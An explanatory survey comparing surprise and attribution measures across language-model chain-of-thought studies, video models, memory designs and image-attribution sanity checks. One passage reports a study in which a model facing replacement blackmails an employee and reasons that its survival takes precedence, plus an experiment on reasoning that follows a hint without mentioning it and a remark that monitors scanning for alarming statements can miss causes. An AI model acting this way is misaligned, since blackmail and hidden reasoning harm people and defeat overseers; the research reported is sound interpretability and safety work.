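A language model predicts each token in a text, then uses that token to predict what follows. Surprise measures how unexpected the token was, while attribution measures how much it contributed to the later predictions.

An invented example shows how far the scores can differ. After "The frozen triangular lake was safe to", a model gives "walk" a probability of 80%, "swim" 5% and all other words together 15%. The last column of the table gives the KL divergence of this prediction from the one the model makes when a word is deleted.

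| Word | Probability when it appeared | Surprise | Prediction without it (walk/swim/other) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangular | 1/65,536 | 16 bits | 79% / 6% / 15% | 0.001 bits |
| frozen | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 5% / 70% / 25% | 2.90 bits |
| to | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.1% / 0.1% / 99.8% | 7.59 bits |

The two rankings are exactly opposite. "Triangular" is by far the most surprising word, but a lake's shape barely affects what people can safely do there. Deleting "frozen" changes the prediction from walking to swimming. Deleting "to" has the largest effect, but only because "walk" can't grammatically follow "was safe".

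The score for "to" can exceed the word's surprise because it was measured by deleting the word, which creates a different text. The rule that an observation can't improve a correct prediction by more than its own surprise applies to comparing knowing a word with not knowing it. If the model instead averages over all the words that could have followed "safe", then "to" makes up a quarter of the average, which limits its score to 2 bits. "Frozen" would still score close to 2.9 bits, because few of its possible replacements imply ice. That would make it the most influential of the three words, though "triangular" would still be the most surprising.

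If the next word is "walk", its surprise is 0.32 bits. This shows that the model predicted it well, but not that "frozen" was the reason.

In ordinary text, surprising words are often influential too. If an article introduces a scientist with a rare surname, the name might have a surprise of 20 bits at its first mention and only 2 bits at each later one, because the first mention supplied information that the earlier text did not contain.

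### A correlation in an older text model

*Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (Kim, Wiseman and colleagues, 2018) measured how surprise relates to a gradient-based saliency in a model trained on questions and answers from Yahoo. The model compresses a text into a code z of 32 numbers, then predicts each token from z and the earlier tokens. A token's saliency is the size of the gradient of its log probability with respect to z. The correlation between saliency and log probability was −0.51, so more surprising tokens tended to have higher saliency.

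Part of this correlation comes from the gradient itself. When a model chooses between two tokens by comparing their scores, the derivative of log p with respect to the chosen token's score is 1 − p, which is 0.99 when p is 1% and 0.01 when p is 99%. A nearly certain token therefore tends to get low saliency, even if z made it certain.

The relation also has exceptions. The end-of-text marker had high saliency but only about 2.3 bits of surprise on average, compared with 5.9 bits for all tokens. Kim and colleagues take its saliency as a sign that z encodes the text's length. Closing brackets had lower saliency than opening ones (0.24 against 0.32) because the model can predict a closing bracket from the opening one.

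A closing bracket depends heavily on an earlier token, but this saliency measures only how much the bracket depends on z. The correlation of −0.51 therefore doesn't show that surprising words influence later words more. Kim and colleagues also measured how strongly each input word affects z, which is closer to ordinary attribution, and found qualitatively similar patterns.

### Tokens and sentences in a model's reasoning

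Many recent language models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers want to know which parts of it matter so that they can shorten it, check it for signs of unsafe behaviour or train models more efficiently. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use at least four measures of importance, from different families.

| Measure | What it scores | Needs the correct answer? | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
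| Surprise of a token under a second model | A token | No | Surprise-based |
| Entropy of the next-token prediction | A position, before the model picks a token | No | Surprise-based, as an average over possible tokens |
| Mutual information with the correct answer | The model's internal state at a token | Yes | Task-specific |
| Shift in the distribution of final answers | A sentence | No | Forecast-based |

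*Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the first measure to look for "clue" tokens in a strong model's reasoning. The paper has a weaker "student" model predict that reasoning and treats tokens with high surprise as likely clues. The first word of a sentence is always hard to predict, so the paper rescales the surprise before applying a threshold. The threshold is rough for any single chain of thought, so the paper relies on averages over many.

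Entropy is the most widely used of the four. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B produced on competition mathematics. It was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions, so the next token was practically certain. It exceeded 0.672 nats, nearly the entropy of a coin toss, at only 20% of positions. The tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can send the reasoning in a new direction. Wang and colleagues call them forking tokens.

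A token can be surprising even when the entropy of the prediction is low, as in the example of the alarm that rarely rings. Entropy can be used to locate points where the text could have continued in several ways, but it doesn't show whether the actual continuation was unlikely.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether forking tokens matter for training. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, but updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as it did when trained on all tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model did better than with all tokens, scoring 7.7 points higher on one year's competition problems and 11.0 points higher on the next year's. Training only on the other 80% made performance much worse. This is good evidence that uncertain positions are useful for learning, since that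 is where a model has alternatives, but it doesn't show that the finished text depends on those words.

In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Candussio and colleagues (2026) kept only some sentences of a finished chain of thought, gave them back to the model and asked for the answer. They tested six models on tasks that included mathematics and logic puzzles. Earlier papers had disagreed about whether to keep the high-entropy or low-entropy parts, and most hadn't compared either with a random choice. Here, neither reliably beat keeping random sentences. When they removed half or more of one model's reasoning on a set of competition problems, random selection preserved 78–90% of its original accuracy, compared with 60–89% for high-entropy sentences and 40–79% for low-entropy ones.

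Keeping individual low-entropy tokens did help, but only in mathematics. Candussio and colleagues trace this to digits, which have low entropy because the model has only ten to choose from. When they excluded numbers, the advantage disappeared.

The results on training and on shortening are compatible. Once the model has written the correction that follows "wait", deleting "wait" loses little because the correction shows which way the reasoning went.

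Entropy also adds up several kinds of uncertainty. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the vocabulary into "scaffold" tokens, such as connectives and formatting, and "content" tokens, meaning everything else. If s is the total probability of scaffold tokens, then

H = H(s) + s × H(scaffold) + (1 − s) × H(content).

The first term is the uncertainty about which kind of token comes next, and the other two are the uncertainty within each kind. Suppose that at one position a connective has a 50% chance of coming next, ten connectives are equally likely, and the content has an entropy of only 0.08 nats. The total is 0.69 + 1.15 + 0.04 = 1.88 nats. At another position, a connective has only a 1% chance of coming next and only one connective is possible, but the content has an entropy of 1.34 nats, so the total is about 1.38 nats. Entropy ranks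 the first position higher, although the second has far more uncertainty about the content.

In models trained heavily on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, scaffold tokens accounted for 26–41% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found at least 0.81 nats of mutual information between a connective and the content token after it, so the choice of connective partly determines what comes next.

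They also found a flaw in tests that shorten the reasoning. A chain of thought often states its answer before the end, so the model can copy it. Such copying accounted for a quarter to a half of the accuracy in their tests. Once they removed the restated answers, no method of scoring tokens did better than keeping a random unbroken stretch of text.

The third measure is task-specific. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate how strongly a model's internal state at each token depends on the correct answer. They use a statistic called HSIC, which detects dependence between two lists of numbers but doesn't give a value in bits. In six reasoning models, this dependence peaked at between 0.5% and 4.8% of steps. The tokens at these peaks were mostly words such as "so", "hmm" and "wait", much like the forking tokens.

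When Qian and colleagues prevented the models from producing these words, accuracy fell sharply, but blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens had little effect. The comparison is fair only if the random tokens are about as common as "so" and "wait". The experiment also blocked each word everywhere, not just at the peaks, so it shows that accuracy depends on these words but not that the peaks mark where they are needed.

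### Resampling a sentence

The fourth measure is the most direct test of influence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, stop a model just before a sentence, let it continue 100 times, and record the final answers. They do the same from just after the sentence. The sentence's importance is

D(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with this sentence),

where only replacements with a different meaning count. This is forecast-based saliency with the final answer as the target.

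In one problem, the model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four, which would give 20, but the leading 6 needs only three binary digits, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of eventually answering 19 rises steeply.

An older method, forced answering, interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. This method misses sentence 13 because, right after it, the model has a better plan but hasn't done the arithmetic, so it still answers incorrectly. Forced answering assigns more importance to the calculations that follow, while resampling assigns them little because the model would do some version of them anyway once it had the plan. Across 20 chains of thought from one model, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had the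 highest importance under resampling, while calculations had the highest under forced answering.

Both results are reasonable. Forced answering measures how each sentence changes what the model could answer at that point, while resampling measures how it changes the final answer the model will reach. Someone who wanted to shorten a chain of thought would need to keep the calculations, though changing the plan would work better for changing the outcome.

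Resampling can underestimate a sentence's effect if the model soon writes the same thing again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) therefore keeps resampling until the idea no longer appears anywhere in the rest of the text. The paper applies this method to a fictional scenario in which a model about to be replaced can blackmail an employee. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the model resorted to blackmail (KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), even though a human reader would probably notice them first. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

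The startling sentence resembles "triangular" in the invented example, though Macar and colleagues did not measure how surprising the sentences were to the model. Someone who monitors chains of thought by looking for alarming statements could therefore find evidence of a problem but miss its cause.

Some influences are spread across a text rather than concentrated in one place. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved longer and longer portions of these chains into a prompt without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "wait" 30% less often when it had a hint, a sign of bias that a saliency map can't highlight because the missing words aren't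 in the text.

### Videos of impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about physics by showing them impossible events, such as a block that stays up without support. If infants look longer at the impossible event than at a matched possible one, they presumably expected something else. Researchers test video models the same way, using a measure of surprise instead of looking time.

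Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023), in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, trained networks on computer-generated 20-frame clips of blocks resting on one another, objects passing behind columns, or objects rolling into others. Each kind of event had its own training set of 100,000 clips. For each physical rule, the researchers made 80 test pairs, each with one possible and one impossible clip. A network passed a pair if the impossible clip was more surprising in most frames.

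Their main measure was the negative log likelihood of each frame given the network's internal state, which, with their settings, is equivalent to squared prediction error. They repeated the analysis with a form of Bayesian surprise, the KL divergence between the network's beliefs about the hidden state before and after a frame, and the results differed only slightly. This is plausible because an impossible event in these tests both differs from the predicted frame and forces a revision of the internal state. The tests did not include television snow, which separates the two measures.

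The fully trained network passed most pairs for three of the four rules about support and for all three about hidden objects, but it did not learn the rules in the order infants do. Infants also go through a stage of expecting tall objects to stay put when hit, perhaps because the tall things around them are mostly walls and furniture. The network never had this bias, and nothing in its training clips would have produced it.

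Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also overlay the error on the frames, which produces a surprise-based saliency map. When the upper block wrongly stays in place, the map highlights the block, the place where it should have fallen, and its shadow. The map does not show the reason for the expectation, which is the small overlap between the blocks at the start of the clip. Finding that reason would require attributing the prediction to the earlier frames.

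A model that predicts pixels also has to predict irrelevant details, such as the texture of a carpet. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model that avoids this. One part of V-JEPA turns video into lists of numbers, and another predicts the numbers for hidden parts of the video. In the test, V-JEPA predicts the numbers for upcoming frames, and surprise is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual numbers. Each pair has one physically possible video and one impossible video. The model is correct if the impossible video gets the higher surprise, so guessing would score 50%.

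| Set of test videos | Accuracy of V-JEPA |
|---|---|
| IntPhys | 98% |
| GRASP | 66% |
| InfLevel-lab | 62% |

Models that predict pixels, and language models that answer questions about the videos, scored closer to chance. The IntPhys result is striking because V-JEPA had trained on ordinary videos, with no specific training in physics. The other two results are much weaker. On *IntPhys 2*, a harder benchmark from the same year by Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, most models scored at about chance level, while people were almost always right.

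As with Loog's formula, what can be surprising depends on the features, but here the model learns them during training. If the representation leaves out an object's colour, a sudden change of colour produces no surprise. A model that represented every video with the same numbers would never make a prediction error, so the training method has to prevent this.

The paired design makes the task easier than detecting impossible events in general. The two videos share the same background and objects, so the difference in surprise comes mostly from the event. In an unpaired comparison, a possible video of a crowded street might be more surprising than an impossible video of a single ball.

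Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, use surprise where no matched pair exists. Their model, developed at the self-driving car company Waymo, predicts where other road users will be. One of their measures uses KL divergence to compare a forecast made two seconds ago with the current forecast for the same moment. This makes it both Bayesian surprise about another driver and forecast-based saliency. But KL divergence also rises when a driver does what the model predicted and the forecast only becomes more precise. The paper proposes an alternative that responds only when a previously unlikely outcome becomes more likely. It illustrates this measure with two incidents, a sudden lane change and a sudden stop, but does not show how often the measure would raise false alarms.

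### Surprise as a signal for memory

Some recent language models use a gradient as a measure of surprise to decide what to store. The best-known design is *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), whose memory is a small network M that keeps changing while the model reads. The model turns each token into a key k and a value v, and the memory tries to produce the value from the key. Its loss is

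ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖².

The gradient of this loss with respect to the memory's parameters is the "momentary surprise". The memory then changes in two steps:

Sₜ = η Sₜ₋₁ − θ ∇ℓ, and Mₜ = (1 − α) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ.

The term η Sₜ₋₁ carries over some of the earlier surprise, because details that follow a surprising event can be important even if they aren't surprising. The factor 1 − α makes the memory gradually forget.

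Suppose the memory M is a single number, the key is always 1, and there is no carry-over or forgetting. If M is 3 and the value is 5, the gradient is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. With θ = 0.25, M moves to 4. If the same value keeps coming, the next gradients are −2 and −1, so the value becomes less surprising with repetition.

If the values instead jump randomly between 0 and 10 with equal probability, the memory never settles and the gradient stays large. The gradient resembles Bayesian surprise in that it measures how much the memory would have to change, but it responds to television snow more like Shannon surprise does.

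Attribution also uses gradients of a loss, so the two accounts use similar terms here. But attribution differentiates the loss with respect to the input, while *Titans* differentiates it with respect to the memory's parameters, much as *Stochastic Surprisal* does with an image classifier's parameters.

The task still influences what the memory keeps. The model computes η, θ and α for each token, and training adjusts that computation to improve text prediction. The model can therefore learn to assign a small θ to tokens that are surprising but useless, such as those in a random string of characters on a web page.

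Behrouz and colleagues report that the design works on texts of more than two million tokens, and that it finds a "needle", a short statement hidden in a long text, more accurately than the models they compared it with. A needle is usually unrelated to the text around it, so it is surprising, and it is also the only part of the text needed to answer the final question. The test therefore can't show whether surprise is a good guide to what will be useful later. A harder version would hide an important but ordinary sentence among many surprising ones.

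## What attribution maps respond to in practice

In most photographs of dogs, the dog is in focus near the centre, against a plainer background. The dog is informative about the label, but it also contains most of the sharp edges, so an attribution map could highlight it for either reason. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have altered the model, the coding of the image, or the relation between a conspicuous mark and the label.

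### Random weights and shifted inputs

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the attribution maps at each stage. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels.

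The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Those from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however many trained layers were randomised. Results were mixed for integrated gradients and for "gradient times input", which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several rounds of randomisation, though many pixels' scores had changed sign.

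Some of these maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with a single 3×3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. In a plain area, these units are all in the same state, so the gradient is uniform. The pattern of active units changes at an edge, which changes the gradient even if the filter is random.

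Several researchers argued in reply that the tests were less conclusive than they looked. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, answered an earlier workshop version, which had reported near-perfect rank correlations for integrated gradients on handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, each of these pixels scores exactly 0 under any network, and the shared zeros inflate the correlation. Without the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what Sundararajan and Taly got by multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The workshop version had also ignored the signs of the scores, and with the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0.

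Multiplying by the input carries the image's outline into the attribution map whatever the model's weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed that multiplication from integrated gradients, and the maps for images then changed when the weights changed. In a text classifier, the maps changed with the weights whether or not the multiplication was included.

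Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task for the failed sanity checks. In an image of a digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained and an untrained network could both reasonably highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld made images with two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one object determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed the sanity check.

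Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence that an attribution method is good. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that maps score well on the test by changing, and a map of pure noise changes as much as any. Guided backpropagation failed the test but clearly beat plain gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked regions and measured the effect on the network's output.

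Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, changed the numbers that encode the image while keeping the model's behaviour the same. Suppose a network's output is 3 times the brightness of one pixel, coded from 0 for black to 1 for white. If the coding runs from −1 to 0 instead, adding 3 restores the original output for every image. Gradient times input gives a white pixel an attribution of 3 under the first coding and 0 under the second, while a black pixel's attribution changes from 0 to −3.

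Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this test. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a black baseline, because black shifts along with the image. Kindermans and colleagues then added a faint drawing of a cat to every digit and adjusted the network to cancel it. The cat appeared in the maps from integrated gradients with either baseline. It disappears if the user also adds the drawing to the baseline, because the difference between image and baseline is then unchanged. The formula is sound in this case, and the error comes from choosing a baseline without regard to how the data are coded. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) also warn in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that the baseline can heavily affect an attribution's quality.

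### A watermark that is informative, uninformative or new

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a photographer's watermark highlighted in an attribution map for a classifier that told horses from cars. The watermark was more common in one category, and the finding became a standard example of a map exposing a shortcut that a model had learned. But a watermark also has sharp edges, so the map might have highlighted it even if the classifier had not relied on it.

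Clark and colleagues tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the collection, which differed in which images had a watermark (a pale, translucent logo with some text) at the top. In the "tied" version, most of the watermarked images showed dogs. In the "balanced" version, the watermark was equally common in cat and dog photographs, and in the "absent" version no image had one.

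The researchers' design separates surprise from informativeness, although they don't describe it in terms of surprise. The last two columns of the table follow from the proportions in the training images.

| Training images | Dogs with watermark | Cats with watermark | Surprise of seeing a watermark | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 80% | 20% | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
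| Absent | 0% | 0% | Unlimited | 0 bits |

The watermark occurs equally often in tied and balanced training, but it is informative only in tied training. It is uninformative in both balanced and absent training, which differ in how often it occurs.

For each version, Clark and colleagues trained convolutional networks with five random starting points on each of five random splits of the data. The classifiers used the watermark when it was informative. After tied training, AUROC (here, the chance that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat) was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern and 0.79 when the watermark was balanced across the test images. Classifiers with balanced training scored about 0.89 on every test set.

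The researchers then applied five attribution methods to every test image, both with and without the watermark. Three were integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP) and deconvolution (an early relative of guided backpropagation). The other two were LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, variants of layer-wise relevance propagation that differ in how they divide the output score at each layer.

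Clark and colleagues measured the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels, divided by the average over the whole image. A value of 1 means that the area gets no more than its share. They considered four main explanations for a high value:

- **Informativeness.** The value should be highest after tied training. The absence of a watermark is also a clue in that case, so images without one should score about as highly.
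- **Suppression.** A model might use an uninformative watermark to cancel its effect on the pixels underneath. The value should then be higher after balanced training than after absent training.
- **Novelty.** The value should be high only when the model never saw a watermark in training.
- **Salience.** The value should be high whenever a watermark is visible, whatever the training.

A fifth possibility was that none of these was right, or that several were at work together.

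### What the maps showed

The next table gives the watermark's relative importance when it was visible, averaged over cats and dogs. In the same area without a watermark, the averages were all between 1.0 and 1.2.

| Method | Tied | Balanced | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
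| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Clark and colleagues summarise the watermark's importance as about twice the average in every setting. An edge detector, which does not use the classifier, gave the watermark a value of 1.7. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied between images.

To compare the possible causes, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in these values each factor explained.

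| Method | Watermark visible or not | Tied or balanced training | Absent or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 33% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 13% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 13% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 10% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 17% |

They conclude that the maps depend much more on the salience of structures in the test image than on anything the model learned. This means that a user who saw a bright watermark in a single map couldn't infer that the classifier had learned a shortcut, because the same watermark would have been bright after balanced training.

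The stronger claim, that the maps are largely independent of the model, is harder to support. The percentages of variation explained by training combine images with and without a watermark, and training can hardly affect the importance of an absent watermark. A fairer comparison is how much adding the watermark raises the importance of its area. This increase was 14% to 41% larger after tied training than after balanced training, depending on the method. A rough calculation from the published means and standard errors suggests that whether training was tied or balanced would explain about 10 to 20% of the variation among watermarked images alone. That effect is modest for a watermark the classifiers relied on so heavily, but not negligible.

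Novelty had a larger effect than informativeness for every method. The watermark's effect on the importance of its area was 1.7 to 2.6 times as large in models that had never seen a watermark as in models with balanced training. Showing a watermark to a model that has never seen one is the condition in the experiment closest to surprise.

An unfamiliar watermark can also affect a model's output, so a map that highlights one does not necessarily measure surprise. The classifiers trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images, 0.87 on balanced test images and 0.85 on tied ones. Their training had not taught them to ignore the logo's edges, so the watermark presumably changed their scores. If so, a map that highlights the watermark correctly shows what influenced the model, even though the watermark provides no information about the animal.

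Balanced training provides better evidence against the maps, because these classifiers did equally well with and without watermarks, but the watermark still received 1.3 to 1.7 times the average importance. Part of this may come from taking absolute values, which Sundararajan and Taly had criticised. If one pixel of the logo adds 3 to the "dog" score and its neighbour subtracts 3, their effects cancel, but their absolute values add up to 6 units of importance.

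Subtracting a classifier's score for a clean image from its score for the matched watermarked image gives the watermark's actual effect, which can be compared with the sum of the signed attributions in the watermarked area. A large effect after tied training and a small one after balanced training would show that the maps failed to reflect a real difference. If the effects were similar, the maps would be more accurate than they appear.

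### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

Clark and colleagues use "salience" to mean brightness and sharp edges, which is closer to the contrast in Itti, Koch and Niebur's model than to improbability. After tied or balanced training, images with the watermark were no rarer than images without it. To test whether brightness or edges mattered more, the researchers repeated the experiment with the coding inverted, so that 1 was the darkest value and 0 the brightest. The pictures were the same, and the classifiers did about as well as before. The inversion also doesn't affect an edge detector that ignores signs.

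With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it, regardless of the training. With integrated gradients, it did the same after tied and balanced training but made no visible difference after absent training. With deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the importance of its area, which suggests that these two methods respond more to edges.

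Multiplying the gradient by the input would produce this reversal. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9, a dark fur pixel has a brightness of 0.2, and the gradient has a size of 2 at both. Their importances are then 1.8 and 0.4. Inverting the coding changes the brightnesses to 0.1 and 0.8 and the importances to 0.2 and 1.6, so the fur outranks the watermark. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) describes the same problem in another method, which fails to highlight dark areas even when they are highly relevant to the classification.

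This result is another case of the baseline problem that Kindermans and colleagues described. A baseline of zeros is black under one coding and white under the other. Integrated gradients measures the effect of moving away from the baseline, so inverting the colours changes the comparison as well as the numbers. To find out what the watermark did, someone could use the same photograph without it as the baseline, but people rarely have that photograph outside an experiment.

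In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole images. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with pixels described by hue, lightness and saturation. For the tied training set, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. For the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each category and brightened another quarter. The remaining images in both sets, and all images in a third, unaltered set, kept a standard range of lightness. Classifiers trained on the tied set relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 on matching test images to 0.64 on balanced ones.

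After tied training, darkness and brightness are equally informative, because every darkened image shows an animal and every brightened image shows a vehicle. They are also equally common, so neither should be more surprising. But after all three kinds of training, four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened images than in standard ones, and less in darkened images. The average lightness was one third in darkened images and two thirds in brightened ones, so multiplying by the input could produce much of this difference.

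Deconvolution was the exception, showing no noticeable effect of lightness after balanced or unaltered training. After tied training, it gave the lightness channel slightly more importance for both dark and bright images, as a measure of informativeness should. But it also showed the largest effect of novelty in the watermark study, so its success here does not justify trusting it in general.

### How far the results extend

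Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled only the watermark and the lightness, not the animals and vehicles. The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so it receives only about a quarter of the total importance even when its importance is twice the average. In some images the cat or dog may well receive more than the watermark.

Clark and colleagues used one standard type of convolutional network and each method's default settings. Other networks might behave differently, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the findings apply to text. The title *Feature salience – not task-informativeness – drives machine learning model explanations* also makes a stronger claim than the paper's discussion, where Clark and colleagues accept that informativeness and novelty may both contribute.

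The study appeared in February 2026 and doesn't seem to have drawn a published reply yet. Yona and Greenfeld's argument would be an obvious basis for one, since a method can look poor on one task and good on another. But the choice of task can also make a method look better than it is. Clark and colleagues suggest that earlier successes came from tasks in which the informative part also stood out, such as brain lesions that contrast with the surrounding tissue. A map may correctly highlight such a lesion only because it is easy to see.

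### Is it an error to highlight a suppressor?

A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the target but helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose microphone A records a voice plus the hum of a fan, and microphone B records only the hum. Subtracting B from A recovers the voice. For simplicity, let the voice and the hum each independently be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let A record their sum.

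| | Microphone A | Microphone B |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise (entropy) | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Information about the voice on its own | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Information added when the other is known | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| SAGE value | 0.75 bits | 0.25 bits |

Microphone B's signal alone carries no information about the voice, but disconnecting it raises the average log loss by half a bit, so SAGE gives it a positive value. Clark and colleagues regard such a score as misleading because they follow Wilming and colleagues, who hold that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. For example, someone looking for shortcuts might see a highlighted watermark and retrain the model to ignore it. If the model was using the watermark only to clean up the pixels underneath, the retraining would make the model worse.

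Binder and colleagues argue instead that a feature should score zero if the model doesn't respond to it, and that the features that affect predictions most should score highest. By that standard, a map that left out microphone B would be wrong, because the output depends on it. Kindermans and colleagues also say that a saliency method should mirror the model's sensitivity. But PatternAttribution, one of the methods that passed their test, weights each input by how it varies with the model's output. In this example, B doesn't vary with the output, so it scores zero.

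Both sides describe the microphones correctly but disagree about what "important" should mean. An engineer deciding which cable can be unplugged needs microphone B to have a score, but a scientist trying to find where the voice was recorded doesn't. The main danger is that an attribution map shows only one number for each input, so a user can't tell a suppressor from an informative feature.

Clark and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to test separately whether each feature is associated with the target. For the watermark, counting how many cat and dog images have one would be enough. But such a test can fail if it considers features one at a time. In the earlier lamp example, both switches would look like suppressors, although together they determine whether the lamp is lit.

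Every method gave the watermark less importance after balanced training than after absent training. Suppression should have had the opposite effect, so it doesn't seem to explain these results.

### How to test each kind of saliency

The usual test of an attribution map is to delete the highest-scoring inputs and measure how much the model's output or accuracy changes. This test assumes a task. A surprise-based map would rank the ringing alarm from the earlier example above the switch, but deleting the alarm would not change the output or accuracy. The map would therefore fail the test even though it correctly identified the unexpected signal.

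Deletion tests have problems even for attribution. Like occlusion, they can change the output by producing an unrealistic image. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe this shift in the data as a major concern and examine the alternative of retraining the model on the altered inputs. But retraining tests whether a new model can do without those inputs, and the original model may have relied on them even if the new one can. Deletion tests also assume that suppressors should score highly. Removing microphone B hurts the model's performance, so a method does better on the test if it gives microphone B a high score.

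Records of where people look are appropriate for testing a model of human attention, but they can't show whether an attribution map is right about a classifier. If a classifier relies on a faint mark in the corner of an image that nobody notices, a correct map will highlight that mark and so differ from the gaze data.

The most direct test of a surprise-based map is to keep the observation the same and change the expectations. Horstmann did this with people by varying the trials that came before an odd colour. The equivalent for a generative model is to train one copy on each of two image collections and score the same image with both copies. For instance, a copy trained on thousands of zebras should give stripes a lower score than one trained only on horses. A map based purely on contrast would not change. It also helps to check the model's probabilities against observed frequencies. If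 a model gives a meteor 10 bits of surprise on any evening, meteors should appear on about one evening in 1,024.

Forecast-based saliency can similarly be checked against outcomes. In the weather example, if the new 90% chance of rain is right, the fall in pressure should lower the log loss by an average of 0.53 bits over many such evenings. If it rains on only 70% of them, the average loss rises by about 0.10 bits instead.

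Planted ground truth avoids some of these difficulties because the researcher builds data with a known right answer, but that answer is right only by the researcher's definition. In the simulated conversation, Raman and colleagues counted the nod as correct because it removed uncertainty about the next speaker. Yona and Greenfeld knew the correct maps for their paired images only because they had designed the task so that one object determined the label. Either kind of benchmark can show that a method finds what the researcher planted, but not that the researcher chose the right thing to look for.

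Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions inserted into medical scans may make attribution methods look better than they are if the lesions stand out more than real ones. They call for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background.

A benchmark could plant several features that separate the definitions of saliency. Every training image might contain the same bright logo and a faint texture that determines the label. A few might also contain a faint symbol unrelated to the label. In a test image with all three, a map of contrast should highlight the logo, a map of the model's reliance should highlight the texture, and a map of surprise should highlight the symbol. The result would show which property a method responds to, even if researchers still disagreed about which one to call "saliency".
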